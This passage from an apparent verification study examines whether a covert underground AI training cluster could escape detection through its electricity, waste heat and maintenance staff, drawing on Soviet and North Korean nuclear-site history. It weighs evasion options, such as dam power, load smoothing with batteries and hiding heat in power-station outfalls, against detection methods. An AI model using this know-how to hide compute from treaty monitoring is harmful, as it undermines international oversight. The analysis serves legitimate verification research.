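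This is strong evidence that outsiders can measure a secret site's power supply, even when a government classifies the subject and censors what it publishes. It is weaker evidence that they can find such a site, because the CIA already knew or suspected where all three sites were. The U-2 photographs, not the electrical work, showed that the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura made and stored nuclear weapons.

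The CIA's economists also tried estimating the region's total generation and subtracting ordinary consumption. This works poorly for a load of 150 megawatts. A CIA study of aerial and satellite photographs put the capacity available in the Urals at about 6,500 megawatts, so an error of just 5 percent would be 325 megawatts, more than twice the load. Tracing individual lines avoids this problem, but analysts first have to know which lines to trace.

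### Supplies without an overhead line

A government might avoid an obvious grid line by burying the cable or generating the power on site. The table compares the options for 150 megawatts, assuming an efficiency of 40 percent for gas turbines and 33 percent for a reactor.

| Supply | Needed each day | Equipment and activity that remain observable | Heat released at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead line | No fuel | Towers, cleared strip, substation | 150 MW |
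| Buried cable | No fuel | Trench during construction, access chambers, substation at the far end | 150 MW |
| Hydropower station next door | 15 million m³ of water, falling 100 m | Dam, water intake and outlet, outgoing lines | Slightly over 150 MW |
| Gas turbines | 900,000 m³ of gas | Pipeline or tankers, air intakes, exhaust stacks | 375 MW |
| Small reactor | About 0.5 kg of uranium-235 | Delivery of heavy components, cooling works, specialist staff | 450 MW |

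A buried cable has no towers to photograph, and vegetation eventually covers the trench. But alternating current produces a magnetic field that passes easily through soil. Happer and his JASON colleagues described an airborne sensor that could map power lines to within 5 meters from an altitude of 100 meters. It could reportedly detect lines up to 40 kilometers away or 100 meters underground.

The sensor relies on small imbalances between the line's three currents, because perfectly balanced currents largely cancel each other's fields. If 1 percent of the reference cluster's 660 amperes were unbalanced, the field 100 meters away would be about 13 nanotesla, more than 200,000 times the sensor's stated noise level in a one-hertz band. The difficulty is therefore getting close to the line and telling it apart from others nearby. A foreign aircraft can't normally fly at 100 meters over a rival's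 territory, and a sensor 40 kilometers away would pick up many lines at once.

A data center beside a hydroelectric dam could take its electricity before it reached the public grid. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists putting a data center inside a power plant as one way to avoid energy monitoring. The dam is impossible to hide, but it provides an innocent explanation for the site.

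An analyst could compare the power a station should generate, based on its water flow and the height of the drop, with the power its lines carry away. The reference cluster would take a quarter of the output of a 600-megawatt station, but only 5 percent of the output of a 3,000-megawatt station, which could easily be less than the uncertainty about the water flow. A site powered by a large dam would therefore be the hardest of these options to find from its electricity.

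To generate 150 megawatts at 40 percent efficiency, gas turbines must burn enough fuel to release 375 megawatts of heat, or 32.4 trillion joules a day. A cubic meter of natural gas contains about 36 million joules, so the site needs 900,000 cubic meters a day. A more efficient plant that also uses its exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine might need 650,000.

This much gas usually arrives by pipeline. Without one, the site would need more than 30 tanker trucks of liquefied gas a day. Diesel engines of similar efficiency would need about 900,000 liters of fuel a day, or 30 tankers carrying 30,000 liters each. Fuel traffic would be nearly as heavy as the rock traffic during a year of digging out the computing halls, and it would continue for as long as the computing did. A stockpile would only move the deliveries earlier, because a 29-day training run would still need 26 million liters of diesel.

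The turbines would also draw in several hundred cubic meters of air per second and release 225 megawatts of waste heat, on top of the cluster's 150. Generating electricity off the grid makes a 100-kilowatt cluster relatively straightforward to conceal from power monitoring, because one diesel generator could supply it. Koopmanschap and Barten say the same of clusters at any scale, but at 150 megawatts the fuel supply would be at least as conspicuous as the power line it replaces, and on-site generation would more than double the heat.

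However, on-site generation is becoming less suspicious in itself. *From Grid to Chip* reports that since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required data centers of roughly 10 megawatts or more to have generation on site or nearby.

**A small reactor** would need almost no fuel deliveries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, and suggests that a state could covertly generate substantial power in a similar way. One large reactor of this kind, or several smaller ones, could supply the reference cluster.

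Few states can build such reactors, and the paper gives no example of anyone running one secretly for computing. The site would also release three times as much heat as the cluster alone. Intelligence services have watched for hidden nuclear activity for 80 years, so a reactor might attract attention that a data center would not.

### What the current reveals

Measurements of the electricity delivered to a site can show roughly how much computing it could support, as well as the size of its supply. A line that carries 150 megawatts for 29 days delivers 104 gigawatt-hours, enough for 10²⁶ operations on H100s. Wasil and colleagues propose this kind of conversion as a check on declared computing, though they regard it as coarse and likely to catch only large violations.

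The daily pattern of power use is also a clue, because homes and offices use less power at night, while a cluster training a model runs around the clock. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family that includes Llama 3.1, reports that training speed varied by only 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

However, the load can vary widely from second to second. Thousands of chips calculate at the same moment and then wait together while they exchange results or save a copy of the model. Meta found that its power use could change almost instantly by "tens of megawatts" when this happened, or when a whole job started or stopped. Maintenance alone interrupted training at least once a day. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) measured the same pattern in chip power, which stayed level during training and fell quickly whenever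 the system saved a copy of the model.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the swing in power draw for a training cluster of 100,000 H100s. Each chip draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 when idle. After allowing for power-supply losses, the difference is 667 watts per chip, or 66.7 megawatts for the cluster. The power draw rises and falls in a cycle that repeats every 1 to 10 seconds. Serving users should produce smaller swings because it synchronizes fewer machines, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). A strong, regular cycle therefore points to training.

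Measurements from a real site support this. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data from a 100-megawatt AI training load served by Dominion Energy, an American utility. Readings taken 30 times a second showed a main cycle of about 0.4 hertz (one every 2.5 seconds), and the pattern changed completely every few days as the operator changed the work. In one three-hour recording, the team's software found the start and end of all five major bursts of faster activity, with no false alarms in the quiet periods. An outsider with such data could follow a training project's schedule but not learn what the model was for.

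Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that engineers at Dominion, the utility, at first mistook the 0.4-hertz cycle for a grid stability problem and found the real cause only after studying a long record. The engineers had their own instruments and knew that the customer was a data center. A foreign analyst would probably have neither advantage.

Happer and colleagues proposed that an outsider could take measurements by attaching small sensors to cables or towers, or placing them nearby. The line's own electric or magnetic field could power the sensors, and a radio link could send back the readings. Changes in current would reveal working patterns, while distortions in the waveform would indicate the type of equipment, such as the rectifiers that convert alternating to direct current. The team rated the method as promising, with a range of about 100 meters, but this was an expert judgment from 1999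 and did not come from a test on a hidden site.

They also suggested ways to monitor lines from 100 kilometers or more away, by picking up radio noise from the wires or using radar to measure tiny vibrations in them. Both ideas would have needed considerable work to show they were feasible.

### Several sites on one training run

A government could divide its cluster among many small sites, each with an unremarkable power line. But if the sites train one model together, their loads may rise and fall at the same time. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this pattern that uses readings utilities already collect every second.

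Their index measures how much of the variation at a group of substations follows a single shared pattern. If the substations vary equally and every pair has the same correlation, then

index = (1 + (N − 1) × correlation) ÷ N,

where N is the number of substations. With 20 unrelated sites, the index would be 0.05. If the correlation between them were 0.5, it would rise to 0.53. The calculation also shows which substations contribute most to the shared pattern.

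Chaudhary and colleagues tried the method on a simulated network with three AI data centers, and it clearly separated synchronized periods from normal ones. Finding 20 hidden sites would be harder, because the utility would have to include the right substations in the comparison. Sites that exchanged results less often would also be less closely synchronized. But spreading a cluster out doesn't necessarily reduce the electrical disturbance it causes. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) describes simulations in which dispersed AI loads could strengthen oscillations across the grid.

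### Access to data and similar loads

All the detailed measurements require access to the grid. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could get them by espionage or with its own measuring devices. An agreement could instead require utilities to share their records, but a state with something to hide could falsify them.

Some grid disturbances can be measured from far away. Data centers often switch to backup power when the grid voltage dips, and the sudden loss of load affects the whole network. The largest such event on the grid of PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States, removed about 3,800 megawatts of load on July 22, 2026, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. The reference cluster is 4 percent of that size. If the cluster disconnected, a small national grid might react noticeably, but the effect would be hard to pick out on a grid as large as China's.

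The swings may also become less useful for detecting AI training, because utilities have started to limit them. Southern Company, an American utility, limits swings in a data center's power to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. The main cycle calculated for 100,000 H100s has an amplitude of about 25 megawatts, so the operator of a legal site that size would have to smooth it, for example with batteries, and a smooth load is therefore not evidence against AI training.

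Many other customers draw large amounts of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, as well as 137 American cryptocurrency mines. The mines have an average capacity of 75 megawatts, and the largest draw up to 500. There are also between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, according to a 2023 estimate that probably missed some in China.

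Heavy industry can also cause fast swings in power demand. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) quotes a Texas grid reliability official who compared AI data centers to steel mills because of their "very fast, very large ramps". Detailed recordings can help distinguish the two. Mishra and colleagues attributed a burst of activity across a wide range of frequencies to a nearby electric arc furnace, whereas the training load had distinct peaks at 0.4 and 0.8 hertz.

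Reeves located the Soviet nuclear sites on the diagram partly by looking for large substations that no city needed. By the same reasoning, a 150-megawatt line to an empty hillside would be suspicious, and a factory at the end of the line would make it much less so. But an aluminum smelter that uses 150 megawatts makes roughly 90,000 metric tons of metal a year, and analysts could notice if that metal wasn't leaving by road, rail or ship.

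A cryptocurrency mine is harder to rule out because it ships no goods, and it has similar cooling equipment and the same steady power demand as a data center. Its machines work independently, so their power use doesn't rise and fall together as it does in a training run, but batteries can remove that difference by smoothing the training load.

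## How waste heat leaves an underground site

The rock over a data center hides the computers but doesn't cool them. If the air in a 400,000-cubic-meter site had to absorb the reference cluster's 150 megawatts of heat, it would warm by one degree Celsius about every three seconds.

The heat can go into the rock, the outside air or water, and water can carry it away as a warm stream or as vapor. The table lists what each route would need to remove all 150 megawatts on its own.

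| Route | Assumption | Needed | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock walls | Rock 20 °C cooler than the rooms, after a year | 28 km² of wall | Almost nothing |
| Outside air | Air warms by 15 °C | 8,300 m³ per second | Large vents, fans, shimmering air |
| Flowing water | Water warms by 10 °C | 3.6 m³ per second | Intake, pumps, warm outfall, ice-free water |
| Evaporation | Vapor carries all the heat | 5,300 metric tons of water a day | Cooling towers, white plumes, a water supply |

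### Rock

Rock conducts heat poorly. The layer next to the rooms warms first, and the warmer it gets, the less heat it draws from them. If the walls stay at a constant temperature, the heat entering each square meter is

heat flow = temperature difference × √(conductivity × heat capacity ÷ (π × time)),

where the heat capacity is per cubic meter. Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues (2016), in *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor*, give a range of properties for limestone. With a conductivity of 3.2 watts per meter per degree and a heat capacity of 2.2 million joules per cubic meter per degree, both within that range, a wall 20 °C cooler than the room absorbs 5.3 watts per square meter after a year. The least conductive limestone in the range would absorb only 4.3.

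The 2.5 kilometers of tunnel estimated earlier for the whole site have about 0.14 square kilometers of floor, walls and ceiling, which would absorb half a percent of the cluster's heat. Absorbing all of it would take 8 square kilometers even at the end of a 29-day training run, when the rock is still fairly cool.

A flooded mine could store more heat. Over 29 days, the cluster releases enough heat to warm 4.5 million cubic meters of water by 20 °C. At the smaller of its estimated sizes, the lake at Boyers would warm by that much in less than three days. A very large flooded mine might absorb the heat of one training run, but it would then take a long time to cool.

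Burial does remove one thermal clue, the hot roof. *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (Zhang, 2000) includes a satellite image of a uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, in which the roofs of the three main buildings stand out clearly. Those buildings used about 6 kilowatts per square meter. A smaller Chinese plant at Lanzhou used 2.4, and Zhang expected that its roof would be difficult to detect with the same satellite but detectable with newer ones. The reference cluster uses 3 kilowatts per square meter of floor, which is between the two, so its roof might well be visible in a thermal image if it were built on the surface.

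Kim and colleagues estimate that about 4 meters of limestone would hide a 90 °C source from thermal satellites. Heat would take roughly two centuries to pass through 100 meters of rock. An analyst therefore has to look for the places where air or water carries the heat out.

### Air

The airflow follows from

flow = heat ÷ (density × heat capacity × temperature rise).

Warming a cubic meter of air by 1 °C takes about 1,200 joules, so removing 150 megawatts with a rise of 15 °C takes 8,300 cubic meters of air per second. At 5 meters per second, that flow would need about 1,700 square meters of intake openings and the same area of exhaust openings. Each would require more than five tunnel mouths the size of Tencent's. Letting the air warm by 30 °C would halve the flow, but the exhaust would be hotter and easier to notice.

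Warm air also makes the scenery behind it shimmer. Happer and colleagues considered an observer 3 kilometers from a vent, with a distant hillside behind it. Through a lens 6 centimeters wide, points on the hillside would appear to move by many times the smallest shift the lens could resolve. The shimmer is weaker when the background is closer to the hot air. Viewed from overhead, the ground is only a few meters behind the hot air, so the team expected satellites and aircraft to have great difficulty seeing the effect. An observer on the ground with binoculars could see it more easily than a satellite could, but would need to know roughly where the vent was.

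Some sites blow air through coolers on the surface instead of through the tunnels. This allows smaller tunnel openings but puts large banks of fans in the open. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the small fans on air-cooled chillers are distinct only in images with a resolution finer than about 30 centimeters.

### Evaporation

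Evaporating a kilogram of water at ordinary temperatures takes about 2.45 million joules, so removing 150 megawatts of heat this way requires 61 kilograms of water per second, or 5,300 metric tons a day. Cooling towers need more water to flush out the salts that evaporation leaves behind. The total is about two Olympic swimming pools a day, more than most mines could supply without a pipeline or a nearby river.

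Data center cooling towers are usually rectangular units in a row or block, with large round fans on top. Epoch AI counted seven on one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. Its model put their capacity at 210 megawatts, which closely matched the water flow in a permit. But the model gave an impossible 1,500 megawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin when Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The reference cluster would need about five towers like those in Omaha.

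In cold or humid weather, the vapor from cooling towers condenses into a white plume that shows up in ordinary photographs. At Portsmouth, the plumes were visible even in an image with 30-meter pixels.

Soviet planners worried about these plumes before satellites existed. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic project, wrote to the security chief Lavrenti Beria, urging him to move the first plutonium plant to a lake. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes Kurchatov's warning that steam from cooling towers would "compromise the concealment", especially in winter. Others objected that pilots could navigate by the lake. Kurchatov answered that the region had many lakes of a similar shape, and the Soviets built the plant at Lake Kyzyltash.

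Later Soviet plants used cooling towers, and American analysts tried to count them. According to the CIA's *Somewhere in Siberia*, scientists who had seen one reactor site reported between two and five towers. The exact number mattered because the analysts expected three towers for each reactor.

### Water

Water holds far more heat per cubic meter than air. Warming a cubic meter of water by 1 °C takes 4.18 million joules, so a flow of 3.6 cubic meters per second can remove the cluster's heat while warming by 10 °C. A pipe about 1.5 meters across could carry that flow at 2 meters per second, and it would be much easier to put underground than the air ducts. Lefdal, the Norwegian mine, already uses seawater this way on a smaller scale.

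The pipe needs an intake and an outlet. A large intake normally has screens to keep out fish and debris, and a pumping station if the site is above the water. Lifting the flow by 100 meters takes about 3.5 megawatts before pump losses. The water leaving the outlet is warm. In an ordinary summer photograph it looks like any other water, but in winter it can melt a hole in the ice.

A site without a river could use a cooling pond, which loses its heat slowly to the air. Zhang cites estimates of 2 to 8 square kilometers of pond per 1,000 megawatts. The reference cluster would therefore need 0.3 to 1.2 square kilometers, which is hard to overlook in any kind of image.

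Pumping the warm water into the ground would avoid both the pond and the outfall. Kim and colleagues studied this for a hypothetical reactor that gives off 10 to 30 megawatts of heat. One well takes up cold groundwater and another returns it warm, far enough away that the heat doesn't come back to the first well. The minimum distance is

distance = 2 × flow ÷ (π × aquifer thickness × permeability × slope of the water table),

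where permeability means how readily water moves through the rock. For 30 megawatts and water heated by 70 °C, a typical aquifer would need wells 6.5 kilometers apart.

The idea scales badly to a large data center. Chips can't heat water to 90 °C. If they warmed 20 °C groundwater to 45 °C, the reference cluster would need 14 times the flow of the reactor, and the distance in the same aquifer would be about 90 kilometers. Unusually permeable rock with fast-moving groundwater, or running the cluster for only a month, would shorten that distance a lot. The operator would still have to drill and maintain many large wells. Kim and colleagues also point out that pumping can raise or lower the ground enough for radar to measure, and that warm water may eventually emerge at springs. They know of no confirmed reactor that works this way.

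### What thermal images can show

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. Thermal infrared imaging records this radiation, so it can detect warm water that looks normal in a photograph. It also works at night, when the sun isn't warming some slopes and roofs more than others.

The main weakness of thermal imaging is coarse detail. Zhang explains that objects below 100 °C radiate mostly at wavelengths above 8 micrometers, about 20 times those of visible light. A thermal telescope would need an opening 20 times as wide as a visible-light telescope's to resolve equally fine detail from the same height.

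Sensitivity is a separate matter. A satellite measures the average temperature over each pixel, so a small hot patch and a large lukewarm one can look the same:

apparent warming = actual warming × area of warm patch ÷ area of pixel.

Kim and colleagues put the temperature sensitivity of typical satellites at 0.2 to 1 °C. A patch of ground 20 meters square and 15 °C warmer than its surroundings would raise the reading of a 100-meter pixel by only 0.6 °C, which is close to the limit of detection. With 3.5-meter pixels, the same patch would fill more than 30 pixels and show the full 15 °C difference.

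Those are the pixel sizes of Landsat 8, a US government satellite, and HotSat-2, which belongs to the British company SatVu.

| | Landsat 8 and 9 | SatVu |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel width | 100 m | 3.5 m |
| Area of one image | About 33,000 km² | 16 km² |
| Infrared wavelengths | Near 11 and 12 micrometers | About 3.7 to 5 micrometers |
| Coverage | All land, every eight days with both satellites | Chosen places |
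| Best suited to | Large warm areas, long records | Vents, outfalls and equipment at a suspected site |

SatVu's images are much sharper than Landsat's, with about 800 SatVu pixels fitting in the area of one Landsat pixel. But it would take about 600,000 SatVu images to cover China once, so SatVu is a poor way to search for suspicious valleys, though it is good for checking one that has already been identified.

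The two Landsat satellites cannot see through cloud. They would pass over a site three or four times during a 29-day training run. If clouds blocked 60 percent of passes at random, the chance of getting no clear image during the run would be between 13 and 22 percent. Over a year of operation, that chance would be negligible, so cloud is much more likely to hide a short run than a permanent site.

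SatVu sells its thermal images partly as a way to tell when a data center has started running. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) includes images of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that show which parts of the substation are carrying power. The article is an advertisement and gives no error rates. SatVu also promises oversight "regardless of weather", which infrared cameras can't provide. The basic claim is plausible for data centers on the surface, which have large areas of warm equipment when running, but an underground site might show only a vent or an outfall.

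### Warm plumes in moving and still water

Teague and colleagues calculated how much an underwater data center would warm the sea above it. Their method applies equally to a mountain site that discharges into a lake, a river or a fjord. If a current carries the heat away evenly,

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity × current speed × width × depth of mixing).

Sea surface temperatures vary naturally by 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in fairly stable waters, so the team took 0.3 °C as the largest rise likely to go unnoticed. They first considered a case unfavorable to the operator, in which a site releases 200 megawatts of heat across a strip 100 meters wide and the heat mixes only into the top 10 meters of water. A current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the rise to 0.3 °C, and most open coastal water moves faster than that. For 150 megawatts, 0.125 meters per second is enough.

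In calm water drifting at 0.005 meters per second, by contrast, 150 megawatts warms a strip 300 meters wide by 0.68 °C if the heat mixes down to 35 meters. In summer a warm surface layer often floats on colder water and limits mixing to about 10 meters. The rise is then 2.4 °C, which a satellite could readily detect.

Moving water hides heat because fresh water keeps arriving to dilute it. Releasing the heated water at depth also helps, because the warm plume mixes with colder water as it rises and may never reach the surface. Satellites once tracked the warm plume of a South Korean nuclear power station for 100 kilometers, but that station had a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and released its water at a single point on the surface.

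A mountain site would probably also have a single outfall, so its plume would start out narrow and warm. If the plume enters a river flowing at 1 meter per second and stays in the top 2 meters, it will be 6 meters wide by the time mixing has cooled it to 3 °C above the river. Averaged across a 100-meter Landsat pixel, the rise is 0.18 °C, too small for most satellites to detect. In SatVu's images, the plume would be a strip about two pixels wide. In a lake with a drift of 0.05 meters per second, the same calculation gives a rise of 3.6 °C across the whole Landsat pixel.

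Teague and colleagues doubt that SatVu's finer pixels solve the problem at sea. To measure the water's true temperature, a satellite has to correct for moisture in the air, which requires two infrared channels that HotSat-2 lacks. This is a good objection for a faint warm patch in open water, but it matters less at an outfall, where an analyst needs only the temperature difference between the plume and the water next to it. Zhang considers such differences the most useful thermal information for verification.

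### Krasnoyarsk-26

The Soviet Union built three plutonium reactors inside a mountain on the Yenisei, one of Siberia's largest rivers, and discharged heat from them into the river. Krasnoyarsk-26, a closed city founded in 1950, served the reactors. American intelligence knew the site as Dodonovo, after a nearby village.

These reactors gave off much more heat than the reference cluster would. Two comparable reactors at Tomsk averaged 1,200 and 1,900 megawatts, according to Zhang. If the three reactors in the mountain together released 4,500 megawatts and the Yenisei flowed at about 3,000 cubic meters per second, they would have warmed the river by less than 0.4 °C once the heat had fully mixed. At the same flow, the reference cluster would warm it by about 0.01 °C.

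American intelligence found the site by other means, and before there was any heat to see. Lowenhaupt, in *Mission to Birch Woods*, describes the evidence available to the CIA:

- In early 1951 a defector reported that many trainloads of mining equipment had gone to the area the year before. The defector took the project for a uranium mine.
- By 1952 the names of local administrative centers had disappeared from an annual Soviet directory.
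- A German prisoner of war who had worked on the site for several years passed on hearsay about many kilometers of tunnels lined with concrete.
- In early 1957 Americans recovered a camera balloon near Alaska, with photographs of a new city and what looked like an enormous mine.

A U-2 spy flight in August 1957 was meant to get better photographs, but cloud covered the site. By the time the first reactor started up in 1958, the CIA knew where the complex was and suspected that part of it was underground, but was still unsure what it was for.

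By 1970 analysts had much better images. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) traces two power lines to the underground area and steam pipes from heating plants to tunnel entrances. Neither this report nor Lowenhaupt's article mentions warm water in the Yenisei. The 1970 report covers only the town and its factories, and censors removed parts of it before release, so other analysts may well have studied the outfall. The public evidence doesn't establish when analysts first saw the outfall.

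The history of the site is a poor test of thermal detection for that reason. It is better evidence of how large-scale construction can expose a site. According to Bukharin, more than 27,000 prisoners worked at Krasnoyarsk-26 in 1953. A project that size gave intelligence services many chances to learn about it. An underground data center would employ far fewer people.

### Yongbyon

North Korea's main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, is a closer match in size. Its older reactor can generate about 5 megawatts of electricity and gives off roughly 25 megawatts of heat, a sixth of what the reference cluster would. The reactor is in the open and its location is known, so analysts use its cooling system to judge whether it is running.

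Analysts monitoring North Korea's Yongbyon reactor could at first look for steam from its cooling tower. North Korea demolished the tower in 2008 and later cooled the reactor with river water, so analysts turned to the outfall. On January 18, 2017, satellite images showed preparations to restart the reactor. *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (Liu and Bermudez, 2017) reports that a plume of water, probably warm, was coming from the outfall four days later, and concludes that the reactor was very likely operating. Analysts didn't need a thermal camera to see this, and most of the river was frozen except where the warm water mixed in (The Japan Times, 2017).

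Open water loses perhaps 400 watts per square meter on a very cold day. As a rough estimate, 25 megawatts of waste heat could therefore keep about 6 hectares free of ice, and 150 megawatts about 37 hectares, or nearly 4 kilometers of a river 100 meters wide. Free satellite images with 10-meter pixels would easily show a hole in the ice of either size, so a covert site on a small northern river would be very exposed in winter.

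Thermal images were useful at Yongbyon but less clear. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Facility* (2017) used a series of them to track several buildings over months. For most of that time, the pattern at the older reactor was consistent with either occasional low-power operation or no operation. Images from December 2016 and January 2017 suggested a higher level of operation, which agrees with the plume in the river. Even at a known reactor, the thermal evidence was most convincing when other evidence supported it.

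SatVu's *Use case* gives a more detailed timeline from later, sharper images, taken on four passes over Yongbyon in 2023. On October 28 the site showed little heat. On November 17 haze made the signals hard to separate. By November 23 warm water was coming from the southern pumping station, and both the old reactor and a newer one showed thermal activity. On December 6 warm water was also visible at the northern outflow. Analysts could hardly have separated the outflows in an image with 100-meter pixels.

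Yongbyon is strong evidence that satellites can monitor a water-cooled site that releases much less heat than the reference cluster, once somebody has found it. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would notice an unfamiliar outfall among those of thousands of factories, sewage works and power stations.

### Adding the heat to something larger

A state could try to avoid a distinct plume by mixing the cluster's heat into something that already carries a lot of water or heat. Outsiders might then see the heat without recognizing that it comes from a separate source.

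Large rivers are the simplest example. Once the heat has mixed into the whole flow,

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity × river flow).

Discharging 150 megawatts of waste heat into a river that flows at 10 cubic meters per second warms the water by 3.6 °C once it is fully mixed. The rise is 0.36 °C at 100 cubic meters per second, which is about the size of natural variation, and 0.04 °C at 1,000. Complete mixing can take many kilometers unless the operator spreads the discharge across the riverbed, and building an outlet to do that would require visible work in the river. Once the outlet was built, thermal satellites would detect little.

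District heating, which pipes hot water from a central plant to buildings, could use the heat. The reactors at Krasnoyarsk-26 also supplied district heat, according to *Zheleznogorsk, Krasnoyarsk Krai*. But demand falls in summer. If heating and hot water take an average of 1 kilowatt per resident over the year and a fifth of that in summer, the cluster's heat would meet the average needs of 150,000 people, but using it all in July would take 750,000. If the city were smaller, the site would need another outlet for its heat for part of the year.

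Most heating networks also need hotter water than computer chips can provide, so the site would need heat pumps and more electricity to run them. The city's boilers would burn less fuel. At a coal-fired plant, 150 megawatts of heat from the site would replace roughly 600 metric tons of coal a day, and analysts who track deliveries might notice the drop. The network's engineers would know that it was receiving heat from another source.

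A large power station offers better cover because it already has an intake, an outfall and a warm plume. A coal-fired station that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity puts around 1,200 megawatts of heat into its cooling water. The cluster would increase that by an eighth, which an analyst could easily attribute to a change in the station's output. At a nuclear station the size of the South Korean one, the increase would be little more than 1 percent.

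The best time to look would be when the power station shuts down. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Landsat images showed that warm water had stopped flowing into the cooling pond, which indicated that all four reactors were off. If an outfall stayed warm while a station's turbines were idle for weeks, something else would have to be producing the heat. But a station with several units rarely shuts them all down at once, and the cluster's operator could pause training during an outage.

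Waste heat is even harder to detect at a hydroelectric dam. Water that falls 100 meters through a turbine delivers about 860 joules of electricity per kilogram. If computers return all that energy to the same water as heat, the water warms by only 0.2 °C, however large the cluster is. Water from deep in a reservoir already differs from the river's natural temperature by much more than that. An inspector with thermometers at the turbine inlet and downstream of the outlet could measure the 0.2 °C rise, but a satellite almost certainly could not.

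## Running a secret site for years

An operator builds a power line or an outfall once, but a cluster needs people and supplies for as long as it runs. Chips fail, filters clog, and the hardware is out of date within a few years. The sixth premise, that the secret lasts as long as the project, depends largely on how many people this work requires and how long they keep quiet.

### How often the hardware fails

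During training the chips normally work in step, so a fault in one can stop all the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* contains one of the most detailed public records of such interruptions. In 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned for maintenance and updates. It traced about 78 percent of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 220, and network switches and cables caused 35.

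If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have

419 ÷ 54 × 100,000 ÷ 16,384 = 47 unexpected interruptions a day,

or one every half hour.

Newer figures are between 29 and 80 a day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on Meta's later clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster with Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

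| Data | Chips | Reported interruptions or failures | Scaled to 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 47 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 29 a day |
| Salpekar and colleagues, largest scale | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80 a day |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 61 a day |

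The figure of 29, which assumes eight GPUs per server, conflicts with the figure of 80 from the same paper. Salpekar and colleagues don't explain the difference, but some of it may arise because a job spread over several buildings depends on more network equipment. The figure of 61 rests on only 17 failures, so chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 36 to 98.

Network links could cause this many failures by themselves. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour, even if each link between a server and its switch lasted five years on average.

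*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a far higher count for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, with about 44,000 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, or nearly 500 a day. But ByteDance also reported that training made useful progress 97 percent of the time, so each failure lost only about five seconds on average. Most of the failures can't have stopped the run, so the count probably includes minor faults or faults on other machines.

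### Repairs and automation

Software now handles most of the work of restarting a training run. It removes the faulty server, brings in a spare and continues from the last saved copy of the model. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times during a 54-day period of Llama 3 training. Somebody still has to repair the faulty server afterward, or the cluster slowly shrinks.

Salpekar and colleagues list the causes of 678 interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job. About 60 percent involved parts that a technician might have to reseat or replace, such as memory, processors, cables and drives. At 29 to 80 interruptions a day, that would mean 17 to 48 repairs a day. If each took two hours, 48 repairs would keep 12 technicians busy every day, and the site would have to employ about 20 to cover weekends and leave.

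Automation also saves computing time. According to Salpekar and colleagues, restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44 percent of the time. Their method divides the chips into groups that each hold a copy of the model, and restarts only the group with the fault while the others keep training. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay to 3 minutes, which raises useful time to 80 percent. At those rates, the reference cluster's 29-day training run would take 36 days with the new method and 66 days with full restarts.

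Some faults still take skilled people a long time to find. For example, a damaged chip may produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. In the 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions of this general kind, and some investigations lasted several days.

A covert operator with a short project could skip most repairs. If 17 to 48 servers failed each day and nobody fixed them, a cluster of 12,500 would lose 5 to 13 percent of its servers in 36 days. The operator could install that many spares at the start. Over a year the loss would be 40 to 75 percent, so a permanent program needs technicians. These loss estimates are probably too high because a single faulty server can cause several interruptions, although one failed switch can cut off many healthy servers.

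Teague and colleagues concluded that hands-on maintenance was the most serious obstacle to training a frontier model under water. Common repairs include unplugging and reconnecting an optical transceiver, which converts signals between electricity and light, and cleaning dust off a fiber. A technician in a mine can walk to the rack and do this in minutes, so Teague and colleagues expect underground sites to be much easier to maintain.

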